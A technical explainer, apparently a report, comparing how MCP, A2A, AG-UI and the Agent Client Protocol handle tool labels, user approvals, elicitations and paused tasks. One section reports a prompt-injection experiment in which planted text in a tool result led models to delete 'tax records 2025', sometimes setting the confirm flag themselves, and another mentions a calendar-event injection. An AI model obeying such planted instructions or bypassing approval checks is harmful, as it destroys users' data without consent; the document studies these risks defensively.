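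Some of these labels are neither lies nor careless mistakes. Sending an email only adds something, so a developer who follows the maintainers' wording might call it non-destructive. The human checkers also thought the AI models had counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) deals with a related problem, tool descriptions that do not match the code. It proposes that clients check tools before offering them to the model, and that registries show users whether anyone has verified each tool. Both remedies would also suit annotations.

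### When each side leaves it to the other

Good tool labels don't protect users if the host never asks for approval. Yao and colleagues traced the default behavior of 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were software development kits (SDKs) for building agents. They found no approval step in 16 of the applications or in any of the SDKs. In 39 of the 41 hosts, labeling a tool as destructive made no difference, because the host either asked for approval regardless of the label or never asked. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,723 applications on GitHub, of which 90.8% kept logs but only 37.2% made tool calls wait for approval.

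Servers seldom make up for this. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation of their own (95% confidence interval 82–95%). Of 168 tools that use elicitation by default to ask the user before a destructive action, only 38 refuse to run when the host cannot pass on the question. Another 30 run anyway, and the other 100 accept a flag that the AI model can set itself. The developers of a server for the mapping program QGIS turned its confirmation off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", though most of the hosts in the study do not.

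In one experiment, agents built with four of the kits had to list some notes and delete the one called "old draft". The list came back with an added instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well, an attack known as prompt injection. Of five low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never followed the added instruction, and the other four deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs. When the server's only safeguard was a label marking the tool as destructive, all 180 attempts succeeded. Another version of the server required the argument `confirm=true`, but the models supplied it themselves, and 127 of 169 attempts succeeded even when the planted text never mentioned the argument. More capable models may be less likely to follow such instructions, but the default setup would not stop the deletion if they did.

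Across the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairings of an application with a destructive tool had no enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers this to 47.5%. Both figures are shares of possible pairings and give obscure applications the same weight as popular ones, so they do not measure how often real users are not asked for approval.

The study also estimated that if every application could relay elicitations, the unapproved share would fall only from 60.7% to 56.7%, because so few tools use them. The host rule would cut it to 5.4%. That result is the best evidence for the maintainers' view that labels can feed a policy, though the study assumed that servers were honest. The rule would also interrupt users more often. Among tools that the program had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairings in which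 the user faces a question would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

Making servers stricter has a different drawback. If every destructive tool refused to run without an elicitation, 71.0% of pairings with the applications would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would come after the user had already approved the call in the host, because the server cannot detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts declare whether they obtain human approval, so that servers need to refuse only when the user has not been asked.

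### Proposals for new hints

The Model Context Protocol project has set up a Tool Annotations Interest Group to consider changes to the hints. Its charter of 20 April 2026 names Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators. The group can only recommend changes, which must go through formal Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs).

SEP-1862, a draft by Morrow, would let a host send a call's arguments to the server before making the call and receive labels that fit those arguments. At present, a tool that can both list and delete files needs the label for its most dangerous use, so the user gets a warning even when the agent is only listing files. The draft would solve this problem in the protocol, while Anthropic's directory solves it by making developers split their tools.

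SEP-1913, by Morrow and Reichel, concerns the data that passes through a tool, and its labels could mark a result as private or possibly malicious. These labels address a danger that the current hints don't cover even when they are accurate. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack in which an agent reads the description of a Google Calendar event through an MCP server, and the description leads it to misuse a tool for running code.

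In the earlier example, `list_events` is correctly labeled read-only, and the host runs it without asking the user for approval. But the result could include a stranger's calendar invitation that contains instructions for the agent. If the result carried a warning, the host could ask for approval before later calls that might send data out, though the warning would not make the model better at resisting the instructions.

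A third draft, SEP-1984, would add a broader set of annotations for company policies and for what users see. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected that an early version didn't make clear how a client would behave differently when it saw them. The maintainers now suggest asking how each proposed hint would change a client's behavior. They also suggest asking whether the hint is useful only if it is true. If so, they consider it a contract and think it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it.

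In November 2026, the interest group's page still listed two open questions: whether labels should be able to change between calls, and whether results should include them. Developers can already try a new label in a tool's `_meta` field, which accepts custom data, but other companies' hosts will ignore a label they do not recognise.

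## How does a long-running task pause for an answer?

The consent prompts and elicitations described so far appear around a tool call, when the traveller is probably still looking at the phone. Some tasks take much longer. If Saturday's cheap seats have sold out, the travel company's agent might watch for returned tickets all evening and find one while the traveller is at dinner. The agent then has to pause, save its progress, and keep its question available until the traveller checks the phone.

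A2A and MCP both handle such a pause with a task, a record that has an identifier and a state and outlasts any single connection. Tasks are central to A2A, but in MCP they belong to an optional extension that covers only tool calls.

### The life of an A2A task

The client starts by sending the agent a message. The agent can answer a simple request with another message, but for longer work it creates a task. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists nine task states for version 1.0. One is a placeholder for an unknown state, and Ghumare sorts the other eight into three groups:

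- Active: `SUBMITTED` (the agent has acknowledged the task) and `WORKING`.
- Interrupted: `INPUT_REQUIRED` (the agent needs more input) and `AUTH_REQUIRED` (the agent needs authorization).
- Terminal: `COMPLETED`, `FAILED`, `CANCELED` and `REJECTED` (the agent has decided not to do the work).

In the messages themselves, each name has the prefix `TASK_STATE_`.

A task can resume from an interrupted state but not from a terminal one. Suppose the travel agent stops waiting at 22:00 and marks the task as failed, and the traveller replies "yes" at 22:15. The agent returns an error, and the assistant has to start a new task, which can refer back to the old one. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* justifies this rule by saying that it lets clients rely on the record of a finished task. However, the traveller needs a new search, and the seat may no longer be available.

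The states are also coarse. A struggling agent and one about to succeed are both in `WORKING`, and only an optional status message can distinguish them.

A client can learn of a change in three ways:

- Polling: the client calls `GetTask` at intervals. This is the simplest method, but the client discovers a question only the next time it checks.
- Streaming: the client holds a connection open, and the agent sends each update as it happens. Several clients can follow the same task, so two people travelling together could both watch the booking.
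- Webhook: the client registers a web address, and the agent sends updates there. The agent MUST try at least once to deliver each update, but MAY stop trying after repeated failures.

Streaming and webhooks are optional, and the agent card shows whether an agent supports them. A webhook suits a long wait best, but a phone can't normally receive one, so the assistant's makers would have to receive it on their own server and then send the traveller a notification.

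The specification is inconsistent about whether `SendMessage` waits for the task. Its description of the operation requires the agent to return immediately, but under its description of the settings, the call waits by default until the task finishes or is interrupted. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and warns that it causes timeouts on long jobs. An assistant expecting an evening-long search should set `returnImmediately` to true.

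### A question and its answer

When the travel agent finds a ticket, it changes the task's state and puts its question in the status. The assistant receives this:

```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "trip-41",
    "contextId": "ctx-7",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [
          { "text": "I found a £54 seat. It is non-refundable. Shall I book it?" }
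        ]
      },
      "timestamp": "2026-12-03T20:10:00Z"
    }
  }
}
```

The assistant shows the question to the traveller and sends the reply as a new message with the same task identifier:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "m3",
    "taskId": "trip-41",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Yes, book it." }]
  }
}
```

The travel agent moves the task back to `WORKING`, buys the ticket and moves the task to `COMPLETED`. It attaches the ticket as an artifact, A2A's name for a task's output. If it needs more information first, it can return the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and ask again.

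`ROLE_USER` means only that the message came from the client, according to the matching definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. It isn't evidence that a person wrote the reply.

An agent may also ask for clarification in a plain message before it creates a task. Without a task, there is no `INPUT_REQUIRED` state to alert the client, and the message has no standard field that marks it as a question. A carelessly written client could therefore treat a question such as "Which station do you want to leave from?" as the finished result.

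### What a free-form question costs

A2A 1.0 messages can contain text, a file, a link or structured data, but the protocol has no standard format for a question. The assistant in the example receives the question as an English sentence. With an MCP elicitation, it would have received a yes-or-no field, which it could turn into a checkbox without understanding the question.

The reply is free-form too, so the travel agent has to interpret it. "Fine, if there's a table" might mean yes or no, depending on whether the seat has one. A2A also has no equivalent of elicitation's three actions, so the assistant has no standard way to report that the traveller dismissed the question without deciding.

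A more dangerous gap is that the reply identifies the task but not the question. Suppose the £54 seat sells while the traveller is typing, and the agent replaces its question with one about a £59 seat. When the traveller's "yes" arrives, nothing in the standard fields shows which fare it was for. A developer could put a question number in the message's metadata, but the assistant would have to be programmed to return it.

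An agent can pause its task without asking a question or telling the assistant why it paused. The status message is an optional field, and the rules for `INPUT_REQUIRED` do not make it compulsory.

One big advantage of free-form replies over MCP's forms is that the traveller can always write "No, but try Sunday". Two companies could also agree to exchange structured forms inside A2A messages, though A2A was meant to make such private arrangements unnecessary.

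While the task is waiting, an assistant that lost its connection can use `GetTask` to fetch the current status again, including the question. But agents decide which messages to keep in a task's history, and messages "MUST NOT be considered a reliable delivery mechanism for critical information". If the traveller later disputes the non-refundable fare, the travel agent may not have kept a copy of the question.

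### When the agent needs authorization

The list of states defines `AUTH_REQUIRED` narrowly as "authentication is required to proceed", and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* uses the same wording. Section 7.6 of the A2A Protocol is broader. Its two examples are an agent that needs an access token to call another service and "an agent requiring human approval before a destructive action is taken".

An agent that enters this state MUST include a message explaining what authorization it needs, unless the two sides have already arranged this another way. The message is free-form. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity systems for agents, includes a sample in which the only description of the action is the sentence "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." Software that enforces a company's rules has no field where it can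 look up the operation's name.

An approval takes a different route from an answer to `INPUT_REQUIRED`. A2A 1.0 calls whatever represents the approval a "credential", and by default the agent MUST arrange to receive it outside the A2A conversation, for example through its own web page. The client can also send a message on the task, but the only purposes the specification lists are to negotiate, correct or reject the request. On a strict reading, the assistant can pass on a "no" that the traveller types, but a typed "yes" counts only if the vendors have agreed on a way to send approvals through A2A.

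This makes sense for passwords and access tokens, which every agent along the way could otherwise read, but it is awkward for a simple approval. A developer who only needs a yes or no may well choose `INPUT_REQUIRED` for convenience, so two travel agents could use different states to ask the same question about a non-refundable fare.

### How a request travels up the chain

Suppose the travel company buys its rail tickets through a reseller, which has an agent of its own. To apply a discount, the reseller's agent needs access to the traveller's railcard account, but the traveller is two agents away. Section 7.6.2 of the released A2A 1.0 text covers this situation. A client that is itself an agent working on a task "may further delegate the authorization request to its client" by putting its own task into `AUTH_REQUIRED`. The request moves like this:

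1. The reseller's agent puts its task into `AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains that it needs access to the railcard account.
2. The travel agent, which is the client for that task, can't sign in on the traveller's behalf. It puts its own task, the one it received from the assistant, into `AUTH_REQUIRED`.
3. The assistant sees the change and asks the traveller to sign in.
4. The traveller signs in on a web page, and the credential goes directly to the reseller's agent.
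5. The reseller's agent resumes work, without waiting for a message from the travel agent.

After the fourth step, the travel agent and the assistant may receive no notice that anything has happened, so the specification recommends that each client subscribe to updates, register a webhook or begin polling. If the travel agent polls once a minute, the phone may still show "Sign-in needed" well after the traveller has signed in, and a worried traveller may sign in again.

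AGNTCY writes that the request propagates until it reaches "something, ultimately someone, that can decide". The released rule is weaker, because "may" permits the travel agent to pass the request up but doesn't require it to. The agent could instead turn the request down or find the authorization elsewhere. The rule also covers only authorization. An agent could use `INPUT_REQUIRED` the same way to pass an ordinary question up the chain, but section 7.6.2 has no instructions for this.

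Agents that can reach a person directly don't have to use the chain, and A2A 1.0 describes `AUTH_REQUIRED` as a fallback. AGNTCY's own software can hold a tool call and send a notification to a registered device, showing which agent is calling which tool. That approval runs on a short timer, so it doesn't suit someone who can't respond quickly. AGNTCY proposes connecting this approval step to A2A, so that a call needing approval would pause the A2A task instead of failing. The person at the top of the chain would then see both the goal they set and the action an agent is requesting.

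Under section 7.6.4 of the working draft, an agent must not treat the move into `AUTH_REQUIRED` as permission for anything. This rule was still in draft in August 2026, according to AGNTCY. Ghumare presents it as part of the specification, but a copy of the 1.0 text from June 2026 ends at section 7.6.3. Neither the draft nor the 1.0 text defines what a granted authorization covers.

### Tasks in MCP

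The travel agent may face the same wait when it calls a tool. Suppose the rail operator's MCP server offers a tool, `wait_for_seat`, that watches for returned tickets, and the assistant calls the server directly.

The assistant declares on each request that it supports the Tasks extension, and the server alone decides whether a call should become a task. If it does, the server replies at once with `resultType: "task"` and a handle containing a task identifier, a status, a suggested polling interval and a time limit. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, requires the server to store the task before returning the handle, so the assistant can safely disconnect and come back later.

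The assistant then calls `tasks/get` at intervals. The status is `working` until a seat turns up, and then the reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "c41f...e07",
    "status": "input_required",
    "createdAt": "2026-12-03T18:00:00Z",
    "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-03T20:10:00Z",
    "ttlMs": 14400000,
    "pollIntervalMs": 30000,
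    "inputRequests": {
      "fare_54": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "A £54 seat is available. It is non-refundable.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "book_it": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Book this seat" }
            },
            "required": ["book_it"]
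          }
        }
      },
      "coach": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Would you like the quiet coach?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "quiet": { "type": "boolean" } }
          }
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Here `resultType` is `complete` because the `tasks/get` request has finished, although the task hasn't. The two entries in `inputRequests` follow the same rules as any other elicitation. While the task is running, the server can add a question to it, and the assistant will find the question on its next poll. Tasks therefore partly make up for the loss of unprompted questions in MCP 2026-07-28.

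The traveller accepts the fare but hasn't decided about the coach, so the assistant sends one answer:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 12, "method": "tasks/update",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "c41f...e07",
    "inputResponses": {
      "fare_54": { "action": "accept", "content": { "book_it": true } }
    }
  }
}
```

If the client answers only one of two requests, the server MAY accept that answer and keep the task in `input_required` until the other arrives. Unlike a multi round-trip request, a task doesn't require the client to repeat the original tool call.

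The server MUST NOT use the same key for two different questions during the life of a task. Each poll returns every unanswered question, so the assistant needs the keys to avoid showing the traveller the same question every thirty seconds. Unique keys also prevent the mix-up that can happen in A2A. If the £54 seat sells and the server asks about a £59 one, it has to use a new key, such as `fare_59`. When the traveller's late answer to `fare_54` arrives, the server SHOULD ignore it, so that approval of the £54 fare can't buy the £59 seat.

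But the traveller may not find out that the server ignored the answer. A successful `tasks/update` returns only an empty acknowledgement. Model Context Protocol's developer guide, also titled *Tasks*, tells servers to respond this way and to ignore answers to unknown or already answered keys. Even when the server accepts an answer, the task may still show `input_required` for a while. The assistant should therefore display "Answer sent" and wait for a later `tasks/get` before displaying anything more definite.

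A task can also end as `completed` when the tool has failed, because the extension reserves `failed` for errors in the protocol exchange. For example, if the server accepts the traveller's answer and then finds that the seat has gone, the tool returns an error as its result and the task's status becomes `completed`. An app that showed a green tick beside every completed task would mislead some travellers into thinking they had a ticket.

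The Model Context Protocol guide recommends tasks for mobile apps with unreliable connections because a task's identifier survives a disconnection. The app must still be running to poll. Servers can send updates to clients that subscribe, but the extension has no webhook, so if the phone suspends the app, the traveller won't see the question until the app runs again. If part of the assistant runs on its maker's servers, that part could poll and send the traveller a notification.

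### Why MCP replaced its first version of tasks

MCP 2025-11-25 included an experimental version of tasks. *SEP-2663* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) removed it from the core protocol and redesigned it as an extension for three main reasons.

The first version of tasks made it hard to ask the user anything. When a client saw `input_required`, it had to call `tasks/result` to give the server an open connection for its question. That call stayed open until the whole job ended, so a person who took an hour to answer tied up a connection for all that time, which tasks were meant to avoid. MCP's new rule against unsolicited questions from servers also removed the justification for this design.

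Starting a task was error-prone too. A client had to fetch the list of tools, check whether each one supported tasks, and attach a special parameter only to those that did. In the new version, the client declares that it supports tasks and handles whichever kind of result comes back.

The third problem was `tasks/list`, which returned a client's tasks. Many servers can't reliably tell which caller a task belongs to, and MCP 2026-07-28 removed the sessions that might have helped. Without proper restrictions, the list could show one traveller's bookings to another, so Chang and McCaffrey dropped the method.

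A2A, by contrast, added `ListTasks` in version 1.0. This is possible because agents MUST authenticate every request and return only the tasks that the caller may see. Ghumare points out that before this change, clients that lost their task identifiers also lost the work. An assistant can now ask an A2A agent for every task in `INPUT_REQUIRED` and show the traveller all of that agent's unanswered questions on one screen. An MCP host has to keep its own list of identifiers, and if it loses one, it can no longer find the question.

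Under MCP 2025-11-25, a client could answer an elicitation with a task of its own, and the server would poll the client until the user replied. The redesign also removed this option, and the new rules don't allow a server to start that kind of exchange.

Earlier drafts of SEP-2663 let the client send its answers inside `tasks/get`. But clients often repeat a read after a network fault, which could have submitted the answers twice. Chang and McCaffrey therefore moved answers to `tasks/update`, which adds one exchange per round of questions.

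The two versions are incompatible. A server that uses the extension MUST treat a client that supports only the old version as having no support. It can then run the tool as a normal call or, if that isn't possible, return an error that names the missing extension. In the official example, the form asks for a field called `name` but the sample answer fills in `input`, so developers should use the example with care. SEP-2663 has the status Final, but it lists the accompanying protocol version as 2026-06-30, which the project released as 2026-07-28.

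### The two designs compared

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP Tasks extension |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the question | A free-form message, which may be missing under `INPUT_REQUIRED` | One or more requests, each with a key; a form also lists its fields |
| Who may answer | The client, which may be another agent; under `AUTH_REQUIRED`, also anyone able to give the agent a credential | The client, which passes the request to the user or a model |
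| Expiry | No field for a deadline | `ttlMs`, counted from the task's creation; `null` means no limit |
| Partial answers | No standard way to mark one; the agent interprets the reply and can ask again | The server may accept some answers and wait for the rest |
| If nobody replies | No set outcome; the agent decides how long to wait | After the time limit, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it |

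In the MCP example, the time limit is four hours from 18:00, so the assistant can warn the traveller that the offer may lapse at 22:00. This improves on multi round-trip requests, where the client cannot see when the server's state expires. But the limit applies to the whole task, not to the question, so if a seat turned up at 21:55, the traveller would have five minutes to answer. The server can also change the limit while the task is running. An A2A agent can only write its deadline into the question, as in "I can hold this seat until ten". The traveller will understand that, but the assistant would have to extract the time from the sentence to set a reminder.

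## How does a paused agent reach the user's screen?

Once the assistant receives a question, it still has to show it to the traveller. The assistant often has two parts, an app on the phone and an agent on its maker's servers, and AG-UI gives them a common format for text, progress and questions. A terminal or a chat platform such as Slack can also act as an AG-UI client.

### One request in, one stream of events out

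Under AG-UI 1.0, the app starts a run with one request that contains the conversation so far and can list tools the app offers. The agent replies with an ordered stream of typed events. The agent MUST NOT require further messages from the app during the run. If it needs an answer, it ends the run with a question, and the app starts another run to deliver the answer.

The 31 types of event fall into eight families:

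- Runs and steps: the start and end of a run, its failure, and optional named steps within it.
- Text messages: what the agent writes to the user, a piece at a time.
- Tool calls: the tool's name, its arguments and its result.
- State: data that the agent and the app share, such as an itinerary, sent whole or as a list of changes.
- Reasoning: the part of the model's reasoning that the agent reveals, such as a summary. It can also include encrypted reasoning, which the app stores and returns without being able to read it.
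- Activity: structured progress, such as a plan or a search.
- Subagents: the start and end of work that the agent delegates to another agent.
- Raw and custom events: anything the other families don't cover.

Suppose the traveller now has a ticket, and the agent wants to email Priya, who is organising lifts from the station. The stream might begin like this, with optional fields left out:

```text
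{"type": "RUN_STARTED", "threadId": "wedding", "runId": "run-1"}
{"type": "TEXT_MESSAGE_START", "messageId": "m1", "role": "assistant"}
{"type": "TEXT_MESSAGE_CONTENT", "messageId": "m1", "delta": "I'll let Priya "}
{"type": "TEXT_MESSAGE_CONTENT", "messageId": "m1", "delta": "know your arrival time."}
{"type": "TEXT_MESSAGE_END", "messageId": "m1"}
{"type": "TOOL_CALL_START", "toolCallId": "tc-42", "toolCallName": "send_email"}
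{"type": "TOOL_CALL_ARGS", "toolCallId": "tc-42",
 "delta": "{\"to\":\"priya@example.com\",\"subject\":\"Saturday\",\"body\":\"I arrive at 12:15.\"}"}
{"type": "TOOL_CALL_END", "toolCallId": "tc-42"}
```

The app joins the pieces of text in order, so the traveller can read the message as the agent produces it. `TOOL_CALL_END` means only that the arguments are complete. The agent hasn't sent the email yet, so the app would be wrong to display "Email sent".

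AG-UI's *Events* requires only the events that start and end a run, so an agent could search for trains for twenty minutes and send nothing in between. The app must implement every type of event, but the specification lets it decide what to display. How much of the work the traveller can see therefore depends mainly on what the agent's developer chose to send.

### How a run pauses

An interrupt is AG-UI's record of what a paused agent needs from the user. When AG-UI proposed interrupts in December 2025, agent frameworks had no standard way to handle such pauses.

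Before pausing, the agent sends any state it will need later, with the shared data in a `STATE_SNAPSHOT` event and the conversation in a `MESSAGES_SNAPSHOT` event. Some frameworks save the suspended program and resume it when the answer arrives, while others rebuild the work from the messages and state. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, the project's guide for developers, requires both kinds to behave the same way toward the app.

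The agent then ends the run with this event:

```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "wedding",
  "runId": "run-1",
  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [
      {
        "id": "email-1",
        "reason": "tool_call",
        "message": "Send this email to Priya? You can edit it first.",
        "toolCallId": "tc-42",
        "responseSchema": {
          "type": "object",
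          "properties": {
            "approved": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Send it" },
            "editedArgs": {
              "type": "object",
              "properties": {
                "to": { "type": "string", "title": "To" },
                "subject": { "type": "string", "title": "Subject" },
                "body": { "type": "string", "title": "Message" }
              }
            }
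          },
          "required": ["approved"]
        },
        "expiresAt": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z"
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

An interrupt can have eight fields, of which only the first two are required:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| `id` | Matches an answer to its question |
| `reason` | Gives the kind of pause, such as `tool_call`, `input_required` or `confirmation` |
| `message` | Puts the question in words |
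| `toolCallId` | Points to the tool call that needs approval |
| `responseSchema` | Describes the expected answer, so the app can build a form |
| `expiresAt` | Gives the deadline for an answer |
| `subagentRunId` | Identifies the piece of delegated work that raised the question |
| `metadata` | Holds anything else |

Since `message` is optional, a question can arrive without any text, as in A2A. The app would then have to write its own prompt from the other fields.

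AG-UI doesn't restrict `responseSchema` to flat forms, as MCP does. An agent could ask for a list of passengers, each with a name and a date of birth, in one question. But an agent can also send a form too complicated for a particular app to draw.

The interrupt carrying the agent's question is the last event in the stream, so a phone that loses its signal just before then may miss it. AG-UI has optional flags for an agent to declare that apps can resume a broken stream, or that it sends updates by webhook after a run finishes. If the agent supports neither, the app's developers have to find another way to recover the question for a user who was away when the run ended.

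Some questions reach the screen without an interrupt. The app can offer the agent a tool of its own, such as one that shows a seat map and returns the traveller's choice. When the agent calls this tool, the run ends as a *success* with the call unanswered, and the app includes the answer in the messages of the next run. An app therefore can't assume that a successful run means the task is done.

### Approving an email with edits

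The traveller wants to ask for a lift, so they add a sentence to the email and tap "Send". The app starts a new run on the same thread. Leaving out the conversation so far, its request looks like this:

```json
{
  "threadId": "wedding",
  "runId": "run-2",
  "resume": [
    {
      "interruptId": "email-1",
      "status": "resolved",
      "payload": {
        "approved": true,
        "editedArgs": {
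          "to": "priya@example.com",
          "subject": "Saturday",
          "body": "I arrive at 12:15. Could someone pick me up?"
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

`editedArgs` replaces all the original arguments, including those the traveller didn't change, so if the app sent only the new body, the email would have no recipient. The app may offer editing only when the agent has included `editedArgs` in the form. Otherwise, the traveller can only approve or refuse.

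The agent sends the edited email and reports the result. Three records now make up the email's history:

| Record | Sender | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` in `run-1` | Agent | The proposed email |
| `resume` payload in `run-2` | App | The traveller's approval and the new text |
| `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` in `run-2` | Agent | What the email tool returned |

This is a better audit trail than in A2A, where a reply identifies only the task. But the agent doesn't repeat the arguments in the second run. An app that simply attached the result to the original tool call would show "Sent" beside the old text, and the traveller might think the edit had failed.

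A log of only the agent's events would not contain the traveller's decision, because that decision is in the app's request. To get the decision into the log, the agent can optionally include a copy of the request in its `RUN_STARTED` event.

The result doesn't prove that Priya received anything, either. In AG-UI 1.0, a streamed result has no separate field to mark a failed call, so the app may not be able to detect that the email bounced until a later message snapshot arrives. The working draft of version 1.1 adds an `error` field to the result, but according to AG-UI, the absence of an error still doesn't prove that the call succeeded.

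The "approve with edits" option also lets the traveller partly redirect the work. If the agent proposed to call `book_ticket` for Saturday and allowed edits, the traveller could change the day to Sunday and approve that. An MCP elicitation would allow this only if its form had a field for the day. The traveller can still change only the arguments of the proposed call, and only when the agent pauses to ask.

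### What the rules mean for the person answering

If a run ends with two interrupts, one about the email and another about reserving a table seat, AG-UI requires the app to deal with both in the same request. If the traveller approves the email but wants to ask a friend about the seat, Priya's email has to wait. The chat client from TanStack, which makes open-source libraries for web developers, works this way. It submits the answer to a single interrupt immediately, but when there are several, it holds the answers until all are ready. MCP's Tasks extension is more flexible because a server may accept one answer and wait for the rest. The AG-UI rule becomes more awkward when the questions come from different companies.

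The traveller can skip the seat question, and the app then marks the question `cancelled`. In the guide's example, a user approves two emails and skips a third, which the agent doesn't send. But AG-UI's *Interrupts and Resume*, a September 2026 draft of the version 1.0 rules, lets the agent decide what a skipped question means. The agent might ask about the seat again, choose one itself or give up on the reservation.

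An open interrupt also blocks the conversation. If the traveller types "Which platform does it leave from?", the app can't send this on the same thread without also dealing with the email. TanStack's client rejects ordinary input at this point to prevent the conversation from splitting into two branches. However, the AG-UI rules appear to let an app abandon a question and add a new message in the same request. If the traveller's plans changed, they could then type "Wait, the wedding is on Sunday now" and the app could cancel the pending email automatically.

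Each interrupt can have its own deadline, which the app can read. If the traveller answers after the deadline, the answer fails. This is better than MCP's multi round-trip requests, where the app can't see the deadline, and MCP's tasks, which have one time limit for the whole job.

The guide tells apps not to submit a `resume` after an interrupt expires, yet it requires every new request on the thread to include one. On a literal reading, a single expired question would permanently block the conversation. The September draft avoids this by requiring the app to mark an expired interrupt as abandoned, though the app can't answer it. The conversation can then continue. The guide specifies ISO 8601, a standard date format, for the deadline, but the draft treats that format only as a convention. If an agent writes "6 pm tomorrow", an app that expects a standard date may treat the question as never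 expiring.

A refusal has no status of its own. If the traveller says no to the email, the app sends the status `resolved` with `"approved": false` in the payload, so a program that checked only the status would treat a refusal as an approval. Another agent might use `book_it` or `confirm` as the name of the same field, which makes it hard for general-purpose software to count refusals across agents. MCP is clearer because it has a separate "decline" action.

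Some forms give the user no way to refuse. One in the guide requires a company's quarter, year and revenue. A user who objects to giving the revenue can only abandon the question, and the agent can't distinguish this from someone closing the window by accident.

The two texts also differ on what happens when the agent receives an answer to a question it doesn't recognise. Under the guide, the run fails with an error, whereas under the September draft the agent should continue without the answer and issue a warning. If the app doesn't show that warning, the traveller may assume that their answer was used.

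If a traveller taps "Send" twice, Priya should still get only one email, because the guide requires repeated copies of the same answer to be harmless. Not every implementation can guarantee this. TanStack offers a mode in which the server stores nothing and rebuilds the questions from the history the app sends back, and it warns developers that this mode has no protection against replayed requests. According to AG-UI, an answer could also include an optional signature by the October 2026 edition of the guide, to show that nobody had tampered with the decision.

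### Who is asking?

An interrupt has no standard field for the name of the agent or company asking the question. The closest field is `subagentRunId`, an arbitrary identifier for one piece of delegated work. If the identifier is missing, the question comes from the main agent.

The app can sometimes turn the identifier into a name. An agent that announces a subagent with a `SUBAGENT_STARTED` event must include the subagent's name and can add a description. But AG-UI's *Subagents*, in the September draft of 1.0, allows an agent to label its events without announcing the subagent, and the app can then show only that some subagent is asking. The main agent can separately declare which organisation maintains it, but the standard description of a subagent has no field for this. The traveller might therefore see that "booking helper" is asking for an answer without learning that the travel company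 runs it.

A developer could put the company's name in `metadata` or in the question itself. Other companies' apps wouldn't be built to look for it in `metadata`, and a name in the question is only as reliable as the agent that wrote it. AG-UI handles this identification worse than MCP, which requires the client to make clear which server sent the request.

### Which software uses interrupts?

AG-UI 1.0 was a draft in September 2026 but is now the current release, and version 1.1 is in draft. As of early December, the list of changes in 1.1 included nothing about interrupts.

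Agent frameworks haven't all moved to the new form. In July 2026, AG-UI's guide listed two integrations:

- LangGraph, a framework for building agents, could send structured interrupts, but only if the developer switched them on. By default, it sent an older custom event called `on_interrupt`.
- Strands, Amazon's framework, passed on its own interrupts in the structured form.

TanStack's AI library also sends the structured form.

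LangGraph's default avoids breaking older apps, some of which stop resuming when they receive a structured interrupt. But AG-UI treats a run that ends without an `outcome` as a success. An app built only for structured interrupts could therefore show a paused LangGraph run as finished, and the traveller would never see the question. The September draft of 1.0 forbids agents from reporting an interrupted run as a success.

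### Questions in a code editor

Under the Agent Client Protocol, a coding agent can ask a question without ending its run. It sends the editor a request over an open connection and waits for a reply.

The protocol separates approvals from other questions. Before a tool call, such as running a command that changes a database, the agent can send a permission request (`session/request_permission`) with a list of options, and the programmer chooses one. To ask for information, such as which of two databases to change, the agent uses elicitation. AG-UI uses interrupts for both.

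Elicitation in the Agent Client Protocol is based on MCP 2026-07-28 and has the same flat forms, web pages and three responses (accept, decline and cancel). The response type therefore shows whether the user refused. The editor MUST clearly identify the agent that is asking. Both protocols require a web page for passwords and payment details, but AG-UI's interrupt has no standard field for one, so an agent and an app would have to agree privately on how to send it.

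In version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, an agent that can't continue without the user SHOULD report the state `requires_action`, which the editor can turn into a badge or a sound. If the agent can carry on with other work, it stays in `running`. The protocol tracks each question individually, so a programmer can answer one and leave another for later. In AG-UI, the run has already ended by the time the user is asked, and the thread can't continue until the user has dealt with every question.

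In version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, an editor that can't draw a form MUST return an error, because "decline" and "cancel" report a user's choice. The agent can then distinguish a programmer who dismissed the question from one who never saw it. MCP is less strict, since its "cancel" also covers a browser that failed to load.

The open connection requires the agent to tie each elicitation to the connection that received it. This works well for an editor and an agent on the same computer, but badly for a phone that loses signal in a tunnel. AG-UI ties an answer to the conversation thread, so the traveller could in principle see the question on the phone and answer it on a laptop.

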